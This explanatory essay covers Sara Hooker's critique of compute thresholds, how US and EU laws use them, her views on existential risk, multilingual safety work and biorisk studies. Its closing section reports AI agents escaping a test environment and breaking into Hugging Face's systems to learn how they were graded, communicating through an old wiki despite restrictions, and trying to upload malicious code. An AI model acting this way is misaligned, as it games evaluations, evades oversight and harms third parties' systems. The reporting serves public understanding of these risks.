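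This answers the complaint that a compute threshold covers harmless models, but it is weaker against Hooker's other complaint, that dangerous models may fall below the threshold, because a register of large models has no information on small ones. Hyperdimensional, which argued against using compute to trigger regulation, would also have allowed reporting duties for the largest training runs.

Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that compute is an imperfect measure, that it should not decide by itself how a model is treated, and that governments should revise their thresholds. The defenders think compute is good enough for the first step, choosing which models to test, but Hooker thinks it misses too many.

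### Should the line go up or down?

If governments leave the compute threshold unchanged, it will cover more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* by projecting the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and dividing it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals.

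| Line | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 (45 to 148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models each year (6 to 35) |

The last row is a yearly figure and the others are running totals, so they are not directly comparable. Fifteen models a year would come to about 60 over the four years from 2025 to 2028. About 135 models would cross the fixed European threshold between April 2025 and the end of 2028, with more crossing each year than the year before. The number of models the law covers may differ from the forecast, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe and others may become subject to the law by modifying existing models.

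Kumar and Manning studied the frontier-relative line without recommending it. It resembles Hooker's poverty-line example more closely than her percentile does, because it is a fraction of a reference value. It also avoids two of the percentile's problems, since hobbyists' models do not affect it and developers can check a planned training run against it. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

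A threshold that rises with the frontier also stops covering older levels of ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect on language models as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years, or four doublings, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP were dangerous at the start, the threshold should fall so that it still covers equally capable models.

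Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the government should raise it if tests show that the models above it are fairly safe, or if it starts to cover small firms. Much also depends on whether society has learned to defend itself against the models' abilities. Hooker's proposed formula, which adjusts the threshold automatically, would save regulators from constant revisions, but it would also settle in advance when to raise or lower it.

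### Closing the loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, took up the problem of which operations count. They accept that Hooker's criticism is reasonable, but try to repair the measure. They examine four ways to build a stronger model while staying under a legal line:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer could take a model just below the line and improve it with a lot of further training. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, since they found a measurable gain of about 2 percent in performance at 14.4 percent.
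- **Reuse.** Distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a new model by up to a factor of ten. A model distilled with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25, which is above the European line.
- **Expansion.** A developer can enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting again. This saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, which they would add back.
- **Inference.** Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for an answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would take this into account as well, although, as Ord pointed out, it depends on what each user does.

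These corrections would catch more capable models but make the count less objective. Two experts can agree on how many operations the chips performed and still disagree about whether distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of three or ten. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total, and that developers fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep measuring it. The 1 percent argument is now much weaker, because developers have since begun to use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

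### What lawmakers have done

The first big test was California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million and required a state agency to update the threshold from 2027. A May 2024 draft also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That was close to the kind of measure Hooker wanted, but the final bill dropped it.

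Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer wrote that he was following "certain academics" but named none, and his veto message does not mention Hooker. His reasoning resembles her argument, but that is not evidence that she influenced him.

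President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP. He did so because he opposed Biden's AI policy as a whole, not because he objected to FLOP as a measure. In its last days, the Biden administration had used the same threshold in a rule on exports of advanced AI, which the Commerce Department withdrew in May 2025.

Compute thresholds returned in state law in September 2025, when Newsom signed California's SB 53, a year after his veto. The law defines a frontier model by the 10^26-operation threshold, but puts the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It counts compute from the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, which settles part of what Hooker had called unclear. From 2027 a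 state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and adopted the same $500 million revenue test. The test protects small companies but doesn't address Hooker's worry that a small developer might build a dangerous model cheaply.

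| Measure | Compute line | Other criteria | Counting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | lower line for biology models | unclear on fine-tuning |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | training cost | separate line for fine-tuned models |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10^26 | revenue, for the heaviest duties | includes later training |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10^26 | revenue | distilled models included in the June 2025 version |
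| EU AI Act, with guidelines of July 2025 | 10^25 | Commission can add or exempt models | includes later training and synthetic data |

The European threshold has always been flexible, because crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not among the most capable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria for this include benchmarks, the size and quality of the training data and the number of users. The European Union had therefore adopted a basket of measures like the one Hooker proposed before she published her essay.

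The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave compute another role. They treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present, and said it might use benchmarks later. Heim and Koessler had used the same phrase in 2024, so it does not show that the Commission was following Hooker.

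The guidelines help more with measuring FLOP. Developers can estimate it from the model's architecture, for example with the simple rule of six operations per parameter per token, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so ten thousand of them at 40 percent of capacity would reach 10^25 in about 13 weeks. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta wont sign code of practice* reports that a developer must give both its estimate and its method when it notifies the Commission.

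The Commission also addressed models that pass from one company to another. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for a new one only after using more than a third of the original training compute. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that this rule applies only to other companies. Further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, so it cannot restart the count by splitting the work into stages. SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of its main threshold, while Pistillo and Villalobos suggested 15 percent of the original compute. As with the main thresholds, nobody has shown that any of these numbers is right.

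The Commission has a duty to adjust the 10^25 line when technology requires it, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still described the line as static in April 2026 and cited a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The European Union amended the Act a month later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, links the amendments to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which are separate from the question of where to set the line.

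The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers who break the rules can now be fined.

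## What does Hooker say about existential risk?

Hooker accepts that existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, deserves research. In statements from 2023 and 2024, she argued that the subject had taken up too much attention and perhaps too many resources. She would give more weight to harms that models already cause, such as misinformation and poor performance in most of the world's languages.

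In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, as well as the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

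Hooker did not sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Brownell (2023), in *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*, reported the explanation she gave at a conference in Toronto four weeks later. One reason, she said, was that the statement was short enough for a speaker to read out in full during a panel. She thought policymakers needed researchers to better explain the present risks and promise of AI. According to the statement, however, it was deliberately short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text could open the discussion. Hooker's objection in 2023 was therefore mostly to the statement's form, and reveals little about how likely she thought extinction was.

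In a July 2024 interview, Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), Hooker said it was good that some people were concerned about existential risks and doing important work on them. But she said the subject had "dominated the conversation", and "maybe we are placing too many resources there". She compared it to the study of earthquakes, which is very important but employs fewer people than core biology or medicine. Her view is milder than that of Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time", according to Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (2023). Joelle Pineau also criticised such debates before she joined Cohere.

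Hooker gave no figures for the resources going to existential risk. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the problem, estimated that about 400 people worldwide were doing so directly. By comparison, more than ten thousand people attend the largest machine learning conference each year. Hooker's own earthquake comparison makes it hard to call 400 people too many. Her complaint about the conversation is more plausible, since a few people can take up a lot of politicians' and journalists' time.

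### Uncertain odds and workable accounts of harm

Hooker argues that nobody knows what probability to attach to long-term risks, which makes it hard to decide how much effort they deserve. She also argues that a risk should come with a "viable threat model", meaning a workable account of who or what would cause the harm and by what steps, and that present harms meet that test better than extinction does. In her essay on compute thresholds, she applied a similar standard to governments by asking them to name the risks they were targeting.

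Experts still disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and a signatory of the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the probability of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk of losing control of AI was.

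Signatories such as Hinton and Bengio think an outcome this severe warrants effort even if its probability is uncertain. Ibrahim refused to give a number for existential risk but said it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths, and a 0.1 percent chance means 8 million. So two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 can agree that the risk deserves serious work.

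But the same arithmetic would justify spending on any imagined disaster that somebody gave a 0.1 percent probability. It also doesn't show what work would make the disaster less likely. A threat model helps with both problems because researchers can test its steps and look for one they can block.

Demanding a full account in advance can also lead people to dismiss a real risk. People who worry about AI more capable than humans often argue that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without knowing which moves will bring it about. Hooker's own essay strengthens their case by arguing that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear as models grow. If so, the lack of a clear route from the models of 2024 to catastrophe is only weak evidence that the models of 2030 will be safe.

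Some present harms also have gaps in their threat models. Hooker's main concern in the interview was misinformation, because models write text that readers cannot distinguish from human writing, and social media spreads it without showing where it came from. But she also said that people believe false information largely because they trust whoever passes it on. Her example was a phone call telling voters that their polling place had moved, which requires no AI, so although misinformation clearly exists, how much harm AI adds is uncertain here too.

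### Making models safe in more than one language

The lab's safety research followed Hooker's priorities. In June 2024 it published a policy paper, *The AI Language Gap*, on how few of the world's more than 7,000 languages leading models cover. It warns that speakers of other languages may be left behind as economies come to depend on AI, and that models favour North American views. It adds that the gap makes models less safe for everyone, because malicious users can exploit languages in which safeguards are weak.

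Hooker and her colleagues tried to close part of the gap in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024). They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts that might draw harmful answers from a model. The writers labelled two thirds of the prompts "global", meaning people anywhere would recognise the harm, and the rest "local". In one local prompt, a Filipino speaker asked why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated. A reader who doesn't know that schools there have long excluded the Badjao would not see how harmful the question is.

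The researchers then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six of the languages. Cohere's Command R+ rephrased a sample of the prompts to create more, two models answered each one, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. These examples made up 15 percent of the training data, and the rest was general questions. The most balanced method was to fine-tune the model on the preferred answers and then apply preference training.

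On a common set of translated prompts, this method cut harmful answers by 54.7 percent. GPT-4 also rated the new model's answers to general questions better 71 percent of the time, so the safer model was no less useful in conversation, although its translations were slightly worse. On the native speakers' original prompts, harmful answers fell by 79.0 percent in Arabic but only 32.1 percent in French, where local harm increased.

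Training on local examples alone reduced global harm by 77.8 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for training on global examples alone. Aakanksha and colleagues could not fully explain this result, but it suggests that work on one community's problems can make a model safer for others.

The retrained model was still far from safe. Native speakers who checked a sample of answers judged 30.5 percent of its answers harmful, down from 56.7 percent for the original model. GPT-4 judged 14.4 percent harmful, down from 30.8 percent. Both found a large improvement, but GPT-4 missed about half of the harm that people saw. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the model was partly trained to produce answers that GPT-4 would rate well.

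Other researchers confirm that the problem is widespread. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, including widely spoken ones. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues) reports that the rate of harmful content rises from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in languages such as Hausa and Igbo. Hooker wanted researchers to work on harms like this, which have a known cause and a measurable rate.

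Multilingual testing also bears on the severe risks that Hooker thought had received too much attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that English-only tests may understate what a model can do with dangerous knowledge. Better multilingual testing would therefore help address both present and extreme risks, which makes the choice between them less stark than people often suggest.

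### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Hooker's complaint depends on the assumption that paying attention to existential risk means neglecting something else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

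This is good evidence that one worry does not simply push out another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats it as refuting the claim that existential risk is a distraction. But Hooker was talking mainly about priorities and resources, which the experiments did not measure. Survey participants can rate every risk as serious, whereas a laboratory with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in bias and one in loss of control. Testing her claim would require tracking grants, jobs and legislative time over several years.

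Her view that warnings about extinction are a poor way to engage the public has some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI governance, argue that such warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern rose more in response to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Public interest has grown since then. Axios reported that in September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. It is too early to know whether that interest will last.

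### Biological misuse

Hooker's favourite example of a risk without a viable threat model was the use of language models to make biological weapons. In the 2024 interview she said that the main barriers were access to laboratories, supplies and technical skill, and that the information models gave was comparable to what was already on the internet. She allowed that future models might give better information than the internet, but thought most of the difficulty would remain.

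*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), with Hooker as the last author, examined the evidence for this risk. An early experiment had reported that chatbots could help students with no scientific training plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Two larger studies included such a group, one by the research organisation RAND with 45 people and one by OpenAI with 100. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from access to a model.

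Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate threat, but wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible". They wanted researchers to pay more attention to specialised biological models and to study the whole chain from intention to release, since information is only an early part of it. The studies they reviewed were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and tested planning on paper rather than laboratory work.

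Developers have since become more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither company had shown that its model could take someone through the whole process.

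Two controlled studies published in early 2026 tested knowledge and practical skill separately. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But when the research group Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, it found no significant benefit from AI. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

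Hooker's statement that models offer little beyond the internet is therefore out of date, as she had said it might become. Her point about laboratory work has held up better. However, the Active Site trial could have missed a moderate effect because so few people in either group finished. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Loss of control

In the same interview, Hooker complained that people talked "endlessly" about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, without agreeing on what an agent or the threat model was. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a concrete case from two years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

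Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how the test graded them. In other incidents, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

These incidents provide much of what Hooker had asked for. Investigators can identify the goal (a better test result) and trace the steps agents took through other people's computers to pursue it. That makes loss of control a present problem as well as a long-term one. The incidents do not show how a break-in that people discovered and stopped could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. Many AI safety researchers expect control to become harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor, who also co-wrote the biorisk review, and Narayanan look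 for a middle ground between that view and treating the incidents as ordinary cybersecurity failures.

Hooker's own statements on existential risk date from before these events. According to The Varsity's *Is bigger better?* (2025), she said in a May 2025 keynote that AI risks were "hard to predict, especially in the future" and that policy should follow scientific evidence. Her company, Adaption, signed a July 2026 letter, published by Microsoft, supporting openly available models. But the keynote was about compute and the letter was about access to models, so neither shows what she now thinks about extinction.
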